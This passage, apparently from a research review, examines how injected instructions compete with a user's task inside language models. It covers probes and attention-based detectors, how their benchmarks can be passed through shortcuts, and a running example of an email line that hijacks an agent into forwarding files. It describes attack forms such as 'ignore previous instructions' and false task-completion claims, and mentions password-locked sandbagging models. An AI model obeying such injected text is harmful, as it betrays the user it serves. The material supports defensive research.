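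This shift of attention away from the ambiguous examples is a mild form of dilution. The researchers found no obvious winner-take-all process at this stage, though they don't rule out competition between tasks in later layers. Their ambiguous examples also fit the intended rule, so the experiment didn't test two tasks that require different answers.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They identified attention heads whose outputs decode into words for the task, such as "cities" when the question is about capitals or "opposite" when it is about antonyms. In Llama 3.1 8B, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads on average, a much larger overlap than Davidson and colleagues found among the heads with the strongest causal effects. Competition between a request and an injection would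 be easier to explain if both acted through the same heads. But these heads are only part of the mechanism, since activating them recovered from 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

Some of the model's errors seemed to come from a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", it answered "America". The intended rule links a product to its producer, so the right answer is Dodge, the maker of the car in *The Blues Brothers*. But North Korea is both the producer and the country of the Hwasong-6, a missile, so that example fits either task. Compared with prompts whose examples were all clear, prompts containing this misleading pair activated fewer heads for the producer task, and activated them less strongly, while the heads for the country task became more active. A task involving lists of numbers gave similar results.

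Yang and colleagues interpret this as the rival task diluting the target's signal, and they describe the evidence as exploratory. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that the misleading pair replaced a clear one, leaving less evidence for the producer rule in the prompt. That alone could have weakened the target's signal, even if the country task had no effect on it. A prompt injection would be a cleaner test because it adds text while leaving the user's request intact.

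Their causal experiments tested whether a weak target signal causes errors, but did not remove the rival. In failed prompts, they replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts, which repaired some of the failures. But a weak target doesn't imply a strong rival. For example, the model sometimes completed "Bluesmobile" with the title of the film, which looks like free association rather than a second task.

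In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a JavaScript programming problem and activated the heads for Python, so that the added task state competed with the one the prompt supported. With a small boost the model kept writing JavaScript, with a moderate one it wrote Python 90% of the time, and with a very large one it only repeated the word "Python". In Quirke's experiment, by contrast, an added function vector never overcame an explicit request for the opposite comparison. The tasks and methods differ too much to say why the results differ. But the Python result shows that one task state can displace another while the prompt stays the same, and that the outcome depends on how strongly the state is added.

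### Facts against counterfactuals

Ortu, Jin and colleagues introduced the phrase "competition of mechanisms" in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024). They gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can complete the sentence with Apple, by recalling the fact, or with Google, by copying the false statement. It favoured the false answer in 96% of the prompts.

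To find out how the two mechanisms interact, the researchers decoded each attention head's output into scores for the two answers. Several heads promoted the false answer, "Google". Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the total effect favoring the true answer. They attended to the word "Google" and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of the true answer. When the researchers disabled both heads, the true answer won in 0.65% of prompts instead of 4.1%. When they multiplied the attention these heads paid to the false answer by five, which changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values, the true answer won in 50%. Changing three values in the much larger Pythia 6.9B raised the true answer's share from 30% to 50%.

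This fits the definition of suppression above, because a component detects one side of the conflict and weakens it, and changing that component changes the result. The suppression is weak by default, since the false answer usually wins. It also acts on an answer word rather than a task state, and the two competing mechanisms are different ways of answering the same question. Ortu and colleagues therefore show that a transformer can settle a conflict by suppression, but not that it settles conflicts between tasks this way.

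In the mailbox agent, the equivalent would be a head that attends to the hidden instruction and makes the forwarding call less likely. More attention from that head would protect the user. High attention to injected text therefore doesn't always mean the attack is succeeding, and anyone testing the captured-attention account has to allow for this.

### Distraction without an attacker

Untrusted text can contain a rival task even when nobody has planted one. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built from everyday clutter such as editors' notes, forwarded remarks and leftover interface text. Each item asks the model to process a document, such as by translating it or extracting names and dates. The document contains three stray instructions, for example to revise a paragraph or output JSON. The model passes only if it does the task,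 keeps the right format and ignores all three.

Larger models did worse in the Qwen3 family. Without extended reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to about 38% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues think larger models read too much into the document and treat incidental remarks as requirements. Most of the stray instructions are harmless, but a few are standard prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore everything above or falsely claiming the highest priority.

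The researchers then compared the probabilities that models assign to distracted and correct responses. They collected 131 responses in which the largest model had failed every criterion, and measured their perplexity under smaller Qwen3 models. Perplexity is lower for text to which a model assigns a higher probability. The distracted responses had 2.24 times the perplexity of correct ones under the smallest model, and 1.30 times under the 32-billion-parameter model. Correct responses remained more likely on average at every size, so the larger models seem to keep both behaviours available with a smaller difference in likelihood, as we would expect from a mixture.

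The narrowing ratio could partly reflect writing style, because the largest Qwen3 model wrote the distracted responses while Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones. Larger Qwen3 models may assign higher probability to text in a style close to their own.

Reinforcement learning on 2,000 similar items raised the 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate on single-turn prompts from 54% to 66%, while the perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. But the ratio averages over whole responses, and most of their tokens are unrelated to whether the model obeys a stray instruction, so the probabilities at the points where the two behaviours diverge could have changed much more.

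Failing the benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the trusted task lost. If the user asks for a translation and the document contains a note to use JSON, the model can follow both instructions by returning the translation as JSON.

### Exchanging the two states

The studies of mixtures, dilution and suppression use examples, facts or stray remarks instead of injections. Testing the task-competition explanation directly requires a real injection and involves three steps.

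1. *Extract.* Build a function vector for "summarise this email" and another for "forward the files", both from ordinary user requests in the agent's own prompt format. Then check that each vector changes what the agent does in runs without an injection.

2. *Track.* Run the agent on the supplier's email with the hidden line and without it. At every layer, just before the agent chooses a tool, measure how strongly the residual stream *h* points along each vector. Call the vectors *u*ₜ and *u*ᵢ once scaled to length 1, and assume for simplicity that they are at right angles. The strengths of the trusted and injected tasks are then *s*ₜ = *h*·*u*ₜ and *s*ᵢ = *h*·*u*ᵢ. Their course through the layers would help show whether the tasks mix, dilute each other or suppress each other.

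3. *Exchange.* Give each task the other's strength and leave everything else in the state alone:

   *h*′ = *h* + (*s*ᵢ − *s*ₜ)(*u*ₜ − *u*ᵢ).

If the trusted task had a strength of 2 and the injected task 3, the exchange gives the trusted task 3 and the injected task 2. This should make the agent summarise in a run where it was about to forward the files, and cause a breach in a run where it was about to resist. Exchanging the strengths along two unrelated task vectors should do neither. The strengths may need rescaling first, because a strength of 3 along one vector could affect behaviour less than a strength of 2 along the other. The check in the first step would provide the scale.

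No published study appears to have run this test, though two from autumn 2026 come close. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) paired AgentDojo runs with the same user task and tool-output format, where the agent followed the injection in one run and resisted it in the other. They copied the whole state just before the action from one run into the other. At layer 20, states from hijacked runs raised the attack success rate in resisted runs to 65.4%, while the reverse swap lowered it in hijacked runs to 15.2%. When they inserted a random state from the same layer into resisted runs, the rate was only 6.1%.

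Something in that late state therefore strongly influences whether the attack succeeds. Yu and colleagues point out that a full swap transfers every difference between the two runs, so it doesn't isolate any one component. By layer 20 the state might already contain the chosen action, such as the name of the tool to call. Swapping the state would then change the outcome even if two task states had never competed.

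In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an average instead of matched pairs. Each model played a company's customer-service assistant. They averaged the model's states over runs in which it resisted an attack and inserted the average into runs in which it complied. At the most effective layer, this reversed compliance in 77% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Resisting meant refusing the attacker's request, so the average may represent "refuse" rather than the assistant's original job. Exchanging task vectors would avoid this ambiguity, because restoring the trusted task should produce a useful summary and not just a refusal.

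Wen and colleagues also found that changing a single position did not control the outcome when the model worked as an agent over several steps. This would be expected if the agent rebuilds its task state at each step, in which case researchers would have to repeat the change before every tool call.

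## What changes inside a model when it reads an injected instruction

According to Premise 3, an injected instruction produces the same kind of task state as the user's own request. The most direct way to look for such a state is to compare a model's activations before and after it reads the untrusted text. Researchers have done this mainly to build attack detectors, many of which are nearly perfect in their own tests. But a detector can succeed without finding a second task. It may have learned that the text contains an instruction, or only that the attacked examples in a benchmark are longer or laid out differently.

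### Task drift and the activation delta

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, use *task drift* to mean any deviation from the user's task that external data causes, regardless of intent. An agent that obeys a harmless instruction in an email has drifted, and so has one that leaks files, because both treated data as a command. Their detector, TaskTracker, looks for drift in the *activation delta*, the difference between a model's activations before and after it reads the untrusted text.

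In the mailbox case, computing the delta takes two passes through the model. The first pass contains only the user's request to summarise the supplier's email, and the second contains the request followed by the email. Each time, TaskTracker records the residual stream at the last token, which can attend to everything before it. At layer ℓ the delta is

Δ_ℓ = *h*_ℓ(request + email) − *h*_ℓ(request).

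Even a clean email changes these activations, so its delta isn't zero. A probe therefore has to learn how the delta for an email with a hidden instruction differs from the delta for a clean one.

In most of their experiments, the researchers wrapped both inputs in a prompt that told the model to first list every request it was about to carry out. They recorded the activations before the model wrote anything. The wrapper could itself create what they wanted to measure, because listing requests means encoding each one, including those the model would otherwise ignore. When they tested one model, Mistral 7B, without the wrapper, a linear probe still reached an AUROC of at least 0.995 at every layer they tested except the first.

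### Training a probe on the delta

The training examples came from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions about them. Each example paired a user task with two versions of a paragraph. The clean version was the original text, and the poisoned version had a second task inserted at the beginning, middle or end, usually after a lead-in sentence written by GPT-4. These second tasks were harmless, such as trivia questions and general instructions. The full dataset has more than 500,000 examples.

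The researchers trained two kinds of probe. The linear probe is a logistic regression on the delta at one layer. The metric-learning probe is a small network *E* that turns activations from several layers into a single vector. Training moves this vector away from its starting point when the model reads poisoned text, but keeps it close when the text is clean. The quantity to minimise is

‖*E*(request) − *E*(request + clean text)‖² − ‖*E*(request) − *E*(request + poisoned text)‖² + 0.3.

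The 0.3 is a margin, so an example stops affecting training once its poisoned distance exceeds its clean distance by that amount. After training, the distance itself is the score. For Llama 3 8B, it averaged 0.20 on clean text and 1.30 on poisoned text.

The test set contained kinds of injection absent from training, including malicious questions, coding tasks, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). At its best layer, the linear probe scored above 0.99 on all six models, which ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The best metric-learning probes scored at least 0.98. At the first layer, the linear probe scored only 0.62 to 0.83, so most of the signal appears as the model processes the text.

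When the researchers fed the text to Mixtral 8x7B word by word, the distance began to rise where the injected instruction started and kept rising as the model read more of it.

### A question in the text and a question to the model

The probe might detect only a change of topic, because a coding task is out of place in a paragraph about the Amazon whatever the model does with it. To test this, Abdelnabi and colleagues injected a second question about the same paragraph the user was asking about. The linear probe for Phi-3 3.8B still reached 0.999 in the middle layers.

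In a harder test, the clean text contained the same question as part of its prose, as when an author tells readers what they may be wondering and then answers it. The AUROC fell to about 0.6 at the two earliest layers tested but stayed around 0.99 at the later ones. The later layers therefore distinguish a question put to the model from the same question in running text. However, the injections all began with the same polite request to answer what followed, which could account for part of the difference.

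Another experiment kept the untrusted text the same and changed the user's request. The user asked for a summary of an old chat log, which was full of requests to an assistant. In Mixtral, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for poisoned text. When the user emphatically told the model to ignore any instructions in the log, the distance fell to 0.54. If the model's state only recorded that instructions were present, the distance should not have changed, so this result favours the view that the state encodes what the model is going to do.

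The emphatic warning also changes the "before" activations, which suggests another possible explanation. If a request already mentions instructions in the coming text, reading that text may change the activations less. The researchers also found that distances were similar whether or not the model went on to carry out the injected task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the activations encode upcoming actions. They write that it is "still unclear what these activations really capture".

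### Detectors that never see the user's task

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) passes the untrusted text alone through a model, without the user's task, and applies a logistic regression to the residual stream at the last token of one layer. Its training data contained 20,000 passages, half of them with an inserted instruction. On average, the detector flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of poisoned ones.

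*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes InstructDetector, which also works without the user's task. It combines the last token's activations with gradients, which measure how the weights in the attention layers would have to change to make the model more likely to reply "Sure" to the text. "Sure" is a natural reply to an instruction but an odd one to an encyclopedia article. With only 200 training examples, InstructDetector was 99.6% accurate on similar data and 96.9% accurate when both the articles and the instructions came from new sources. TaskTracker scored 96.0% and 89.5% on the same data. The gradients helped little, since activations alone gave 99.3% and 96.2%.

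Neither detector receives the user's task, so neither can recognise a departure from it. In the mailbox case, both could flag a line asking the customer to return a signed form by Friday, even if the user had told the agent to do whatever the supplier asks. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may raise false alarms when documents legitimately contain instructions. Both detectors still outperformed TaskTracker in these comparisons. A detector can do well on such benchmarks just by recognising instructions, so TaskTracker's high scores don't show that it detects anything more specific.

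PIShield provides some evidence that the signal is more than wording. The detector worked at some layers of every instruction-trained model that Zou and colleagues tried, but at no layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model receives the same words, so a classifier that relied only on word patterns should have worked there too. The signal seems to depend on training the model to follow instructions.

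### Passing the test without finding the injection

Kale and Vishwanath's conversation statistics score 0.91 to 0.98 without any data from inside the model because of how researchers usually test these probes on agents. The positive cases are moments when an agent has just read injected text, and the negative cases are other moments from the same attacked runs. Besides the injection, the two groups differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Position in the conversation alone gives an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, and text lengths account for the rest of the score.

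To remove these differences, Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models and built several test cases for the same moment of the same task.

- A *clean twin* is the same moment in a run without the injection. In a check on four models, 85% to 89% of the pairs were identical token for token apart from the injected text.
- A *harmless look-alike* keeps the attack's formatted block, complete with the user's forged signature, but contains only a notice, for example that a meeting has moved to Friday.
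- A *harmless instruction* is a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- A *plain-text attack* is the attacker's request without the formatted block.

They compared standard probes, trained on the usual data, with probes whose training data also included *matched negatives*, which are clean twins and look-alikes labeled "no injection". They also added the remaining moments of the clean runs as negatives and plain-text attacks as positives, so that neither position nor formatting could predict the label. The table shows the median share of cases that each probe flagged at the default threshold.

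| Test case | Should be flagged? | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Standard probes picked up part of the injection, since they ranked real attacks above their clean counterparts with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. But they flagged so many harmless cases that an alarm was only weak evidence of an attack. Using matched negatives raised the AUROC to 0.98.

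Each kind of matched negative mainly reduces false alarms on its own kind. With the classifier held fixed, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. Adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation, instead of twins, cut false alarms on twins only to 45%.

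The improvement doesn't fully extend to new applications or templates. In new applications, the matched probes missed 42% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. In familiar applications, they also flagged 49% of harmless notices that followed "TODO:" or a fake system label, because the training look-alikes had all used a different template.

Even a probe with few false alarms may not be detecting a task. Kale and Vishwanath used their matched data to train a classifier on word counts in the latest tool output. It separated attacks from their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99, slightly better than the probe. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each application, so recognising an account number may be enough for much of this test. The probe did better in new applications. With a threshold set on the training applications, it flagged 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent,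 compared with 38% for the word counts. The activations may therefore carry something more general than particular words, but that could still be the presence of an instruction rather than a task.

### Why subtraction helps, and where it doesn't

TaskTracker avoids part of this problem because both of its measurements come from the same conversation. As a simplification, suppose that the state at the last token is a sum of separate contributions: *c* for the conversation so far, *d* for the ordinary content of the new text, and *i* for the injected instruction. The three states are then

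before reading: *c*
after clean text: *c* + *d*
after poisoned text: *c* + *d* + *i*.

A standard probe compares *c* + *d* + *i* with states from other moments, where *c* and *d* both differ, so it can succeed without using *i*. Subtracting the "before" state removes *c* and leaves *d* for clean text and *d* + *i* for poisoned text, so the probe can no longer rely on position in the conversation. In a real model the contributions don't simply add up, so the subtraction removes *c* only approximately.

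The delta still includes the content of the text, *d*. TaskTracker's training largely controls for this by using the same paragraph in the clean and poisoned versions, but the poisoned version is longer. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore included longer, multi-paragraph clean texts in the test set, and the AUROC stayed high. But when Zou and colleagues ran TaskTracker on six clean datasets, it flagged at most 5% of the texts in each of the four datasets with short texts, and 86% and 71% in the two with long documents. An unfamiliar kind of document can evidently move the activations about as far as an injection does.

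A harmless look-alike would also be a good test because it adds unusual content and formatting without adding a task. TaskTracker's published tests don't include one. The closest is the question worked into prose, which controls for the topic but not for an attack's formatting.

### The same warning from other data

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a web agent that reads screenshots using a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack was a banner on the page with an injected instruction, and their probe distinguished attacked pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, in the same font and place, the probe separated these pages from clean ones equally well. Its AUROC for real banners against gibberish was 0.489, no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.990 for real banners against blank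 rectangles and 0.718 for real banners against banners with a harmless instruction. The probe had therefore mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it, though the 0.718 result means it may also have been somewhat sensitive to the text's meaning.

Li and colleagues also trained a probe on injections in page text and tool outputs, and it scored 0.512 on the banners. If the model formed the same kind of state for every injected instruction, the probe should have worked at least partly on the banners. But the test set had only 20 browsing sessions, and the uncertainty range for the gibberish comparison ran from 0.33 to 0.65, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

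A probe can also learn which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. Many contained only attacks or only harmless text, so identifying the dataset was enough to classify their prompts correctly. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from a model's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy. When Fomin trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the remaining one, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 percentage points. On one set of agent attacks, probes caught 98.9% with Llama and none with a small Qwen model.

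Fomin objects that TaskTracker, too, was trained and tested on the same datasets. The objection seems only partly fair, because Abdelnabi and colleagues list several test sources that were absent from training. TaskTracker also scored 0.934 on a private Microsoft dataset with longer documents, other languages and subtler injections, down from 0.996 on its own test set but still far above chance.

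*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests injection detectors on inputs with an altered structure, such as a prompt wrapped in JSON to look like a tool's output. These changes mainly cause more false alarms on harmless text, because detectors learn to associate surface forms with attacks during training. This is another case of the look-alike problem, and it matters for agents because they constantly read JSON.

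### The shape of the activations

A linear probe looks for one direction that separates clean from poisoned activations. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) instead treated the activations as a cloud of points, with one point for each prompt at a given layer. They used persistent homology, a method that links all points closer together than a distance ε and tracks how the structure changes as ε grows. The points start out separate, then join into clusters, and loops form between them and eventually fill in.

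Fay and colleagues analyzed TaskTracker's test data from six models and found that poisoned activations were more spread out than clean ones, so points joined up at larger distances. The poisoned activations also formed fewer loops, which persisted over a wider range of distances. They call this pattern topological compression. It held at most layers, though the number of loops followed no consistent trend in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

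A classifier based on these measurements separated clean from poisoned data perfectly. Each item it classified was a cloud of 4,096 prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the method would recognise an injection in a single email. The injections may also not account for all of the difference in shape between the clouds, because the clean passages in TaskTracker's test set came from one question-answering dataset and many of the poisoned ones from another. This difference in sources matters less for TaskTracker's own probes, which were trained on pairs that shared a paragraph.

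The same compression appeared in two models that the researchers had fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Those models received no second task from untrusted text, so the compression can't be specific to injected tasks.

A finer measurement is more relevant to premise 3. Fay and colleagues took each prompt's delta, found its nearest neighbours, and measured how evenly those neighbours varied across different directions. In the middle layers, both the attacks that the model executed and those it ignored varied in more directions than clean prompts did. Attacks that the model refused occupied a more compact region. The researchers interpret the wider variation as extra capacity that the model uses to elaborate the injected instruction. If so, a model can process an instruction quite thoroughly and still leave it out of its answer.

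### How many alarms are real

AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose agents read a million tool outputs and 1% of them contain an attack. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else produces

true alarms: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500
false alarms: 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900.

More than half of its alarms are false. If only 0.1% of the outputs contain an attack, there are 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. For nine out of ten alarms to be true at the original attack rate, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.11%.

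False alarms are tolerable if the probe only selects which outputs get a closer look, usually from a second, slower model. At one second per check, checking the 19,400 alarms in the first example would take about five and a half hours. Kale and Vishwanath projected that, in familiar applications and at the default threshold, their standard probe would send 315,000 of a million outputs for a second check, while their probe with matched negatives would send 74,000.

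Much of this difference disappears with a stricter threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the normal outputs in the training applications, both probes sent about 20,000 outputs for checking. The matched probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of this gain came from a better classifier, which reached 91% on the standard data. In new applications, with a threshold set on each application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of these attacks and the matched probe caught 74%. A probe that relies partly on shortcuts can therefore still be a useful filter, even though it is poor evidence about what the model represents.

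### From a trace to a second task

Every probe in this section gives a single score for whether an injection is present. Premise 3 requires more, because a task state has to specify *which* task. The state after reading "forward the contract files" should differ from the state after reading "delete the contract files", and a single score can't show whether it does.

The results for failed attacks also don't show whether the model forms a competing task or merely notes the instruction. Ignored instructions do leave a trace, as expected if an injected task can form and then lose to the user's task, but merely noting the instruction would leave one too. The distances are similar for executed and unexecuted attacks, which counts against using the size of the delta to measure the injected task's strength, because on the competition account a stronger injected task should win more often. Whether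 probes that detect when a model has read an injection can also predict whether it will obey is a separate question.

The existing methods could test premise 3 more directly, for example by having the user and the email make the same request. If both ask the agent to forward the files, the email contains an instruction but no new task. A probe for instructions should respond as usual, while a probe for task drift should respond much less.

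Another test would check whether the delta after each injection points towards the function vector for forwarding files or the one for deleting them, with both vectors built from users' own requests. Clean twins and look-alikes would show how much of the match comes from topic and formatting. If the delta matched the right vector, adding the forwarding injection's contribution, *i*, to a run on an unrelated email should make the agent forward files. If the agent did nothing new, or only mentioned in its summary that someone had asked for the files, the trace would be a record of the instruction rather than a second task.

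## How attention moves from the user's instruction to the injected one

An activation delta shows that an injected instruction has changed the model's state, but not how the change reached the last token. Only attention heads carry information between token positions, so the hidden line in the supplier's email can't affect the agent's next action unless some head attends to it. The captured-attention account is the stronger claim that the attack works by drawing attention away from the user's request.

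### A fixed amount of attention

At the last token, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream and compares it with a key vector for each position *j*. A closer match gives a higher score *s*ⱼ, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ₘ).

The denominator covers every position, which is why the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a head can attend only to the user's request and the hidden line, each ten tokens long. Each request token scores 2, so together they add 10 × *e*² ≈ 74 to the softmax denominator. If the hidden line's tokens score 0, they add 10, and the request gets 74/84, or 88%, of the attention weight. If they also score 2, each side gets half. If they score 3, they add 201, and the request's share falls to 27%, even though its own scores haven't changed.

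The request comes before the email, and these models only attend backwards, so the email can't alter the request's keys. The email can draw attention weight away from the request by adding tokens that score highly, or by changing the state at the last token and therefore the query.

Real prompts also contain structural tokens such as role markers, and *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits each head's attention into three shares that sum to 1: structure, instruction and data. The structural share matters because many heads put much of their weight on the opening token. Suppose a head gives 70% to structure, 20% to the request and 10% to the email. If a hidden line takes 15% and no other score changes, the other shares shrink in proportion, and the request drops only from 20% to 17%. Most of the hidden line's 15% comes from structure. The same shift looks much larger if we count only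 instruction and data, as *BASIS* does, because the request's share then falls from 67% to 42%.

In some models, a head's attention weights on the tokens can sum to less than 1. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heads of Security* that each head in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models has an extra "sink" that can absorb weight and contributes nothing to the output. The injected text can therefore gain weight from the sink without taking it from the request.

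### The distraction effect

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured attention from the last input token to the original instruction. In Llama 3 8B, certain heads attended to that instruction strongly when the data was clean, but much less when the data contained an attack, because their attention shifted to the injected instruction. The paper calls this shift the *distraction effect*.

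The effect varied with the type of attack. The simplest type appends the injected instruction to the data. Others first add line breaks, an instruction to ignore previous instructions, or a false claim that the original task is finished, and a combined attack uses all of these. The more often a type succeeded, the less total attention the model gave to the original instruction.

To build a detector, Hung and colleagues first had to find the heads that show the effect. They used a trivial instruction to say a random word, followed by one of 30 sentences written by GPT-4. For the attacked version, they added an instruction to ignore the first one and say something else. For each head, they took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its attention to the instruction, and kept the head if

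μ(clean) − μ(attacked) > 4 × [σ(clean) + σ(attacked)].

A head that gives the instruction 60% of its attention on clean inputs and 20% on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, passes because the 40-point drop exceeds 28, which is four times the sum of the standard deviations. In Llama 3 8B, about three of the 1,024 heads passed (0.3%).

The *focus score* of a new input is the average attention these heads pay to the instruction, and the detector flags the input when the score falls below a threshold. The model already computes these attention weights, so the check adds almost no computation. Averaging over all heads instead of the selected ones lowered the AUROC on one dataset from 0.986 to 0.821, so the effect is concentrated in a few heads.

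The main test used 2,000 inputs that combined five tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, with four types of attack. The AUROC was 1.00 for Qwen2 1.5B, Phi-3, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 0.99 for Gemma 2 9B. On a second dataset, from the company deepset, it ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier from Meta, scored 0.97 on the first dataset and 0.75 on the second. The selection rule only guarantees that the chosen heads shift attention away from the user's instruction on the 30 calibration sentences. The main finding is that they also did so on other tasks and attacks.

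A side experiment makes the finding harder to interpret. The deepset data has no original instruction, so the researchers tried several of their own on a small Qwen 2 model. The detector worked about as well with the statement "today is tuesday" (0.965) as with an order to say hi (0.942). The selected heads may therefore attend to whatever text is in the instruction's place, and attend to it less when a command follows. If so, a low focus score shows that something drew attention away from that text, but not that one task was displacing another.

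### Attention taken from the system prompt

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *RAP-ID*, compare attention to the user's input with attention to the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. At each token of the input, they compute

CG = (attention to user input) / (attention to system prompt),

averaged over all heads in two layers. CG is short for "counterfactual gain", but the calculation has no counterfactual, because the researchers never remove the input to see what changes. It is simply a ratio. If the input gets 90% of the attention and the system prompt 10%, CG is 9.

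Legitimate requests also draw attention, so RAP-ID multiplies log(1 + CG) by a second signal, which measures how closely the keys of the input's tokens resemble those of typical system prompts. It then adds a third signal for a rise in the probability of words linked to harm. An input therefore scores high if it both takes attention and resembles a system prompt, or if it makes words linked to harm more likely.

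Attention-based detection needs the extra evidence to avoid flagging harmless prompts. On Qwen3 8B, Attention Tracker flagged 62% of the prompts in one set of harmless requests and 49% in another, while RAP-ID flagged 1.4% and 2.4%. The distraction effect evidently isn't specific to attacks, because harmless requests also take attention from earlier instructions.

However, RAP-ID missed far more attacks on agents. It caught 26% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against models that use tools, while Attention Tracker caught 81%. The researchers attribute such misses to short, direct requests, such as one to unlock a front door, which lack the elaborate wording that resembles a system prompt.

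They also removed the attention ratio to test how much it contributes. The detector then flagged 99.9% of attacks in one dataset but also 98% of harmless prompts, which they take as proof that the ratio separates the two. The test can't show this, because they kept the old threshold. Removing the ratio meant replacing log(1 + CG) with 1, which raises the score of every input whose CG is below about 1.7. If most inputs fall below that value, almost all of them would cross the old threshold even if the ratio carried no information about attacks.

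### Tracing one attack backwards

Attention Tracker and RAP-ID both start by measuring attention. *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs*, a case study by Zenity Labs, which researches AI agent security, works back from the output instead. To build an attribution graph, researchers replace parts of a model with a substitute whose internal features are easier to interpret, then estimate how strongly each feature affects later features and the next word. According to the case study, this method freezes the attention patterns, so the graph can show what the attention heads carried forward but not why they attended where they did.

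Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* applies the method to Qwen3 1.7B. In the main example, the model made a legitimate tool call whose result contained an injection. The attack partly worked, in that the model called a tool for the attacker but didn't send the email. The graph led back from the new tool call to the last token, to the word "email", and to the marker that had opened the legitimate call.

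That suggested the model might have been repeating a pattern instead of obeying the injection. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, and the same marker and line break preceded both tool calls.

The researcher then noticed that many of the attacks failed even though all 544 prompts in the dataset had this structure. For the tool in this example, the success rate was about 34%. Repetition alone therefore couldn't explain why some attacks worked, although Zenity Labs still considered it a contributing factor. This also fits a later example, in which adding a title field to a tool's result stopped an attack even though the earlier tool call was still there to copy.

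Changing the features at "email" didn't clarify the injection's own role. Strengthening them lowered the probability of a tool call from 76% to 38%, but reversing them also lowered it, to 46%. If the features simply promoted the call, the two changes should have had opposite effects, so the intervention may just have disrupted the model.

If pattern repetition contributes, the agent's earlier call to the mail tool in the mailbox case could make another tool call more likely, while the hidden line determines which tool it calls. The injected task would then need less strength of its own than its success suggests.

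### Is the shift a cause?

Hung and colleagues found that attention to the original instruction was lower for successful types of attack. Forceful wording could cause both the low attention and the success, without either causing the other. The correlation is also across types of attack, not individual attempts, and when Qin and colleagues later tested the detector, it flagged every failed attack as well.

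Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to what a head does. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, so a large weight on a small vector may matter little. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives an example, though its "injection" alters activations rather than inserting text. Under this injection, heads that copy names still attended to the true name in the prompt but wrote the false one into the residual stream. In clean runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, positions that supplied only 6% to 8% of the attention to the true answer carried most of the causal effect.

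Experiments on jailbreaks point to the same gap between attention and behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that coarse attention statistics didn't explain when a model complied. It also reports that partly weakening important heads had small and inconsistent effects, but completely removing the output of selected heads did reduce compliance.

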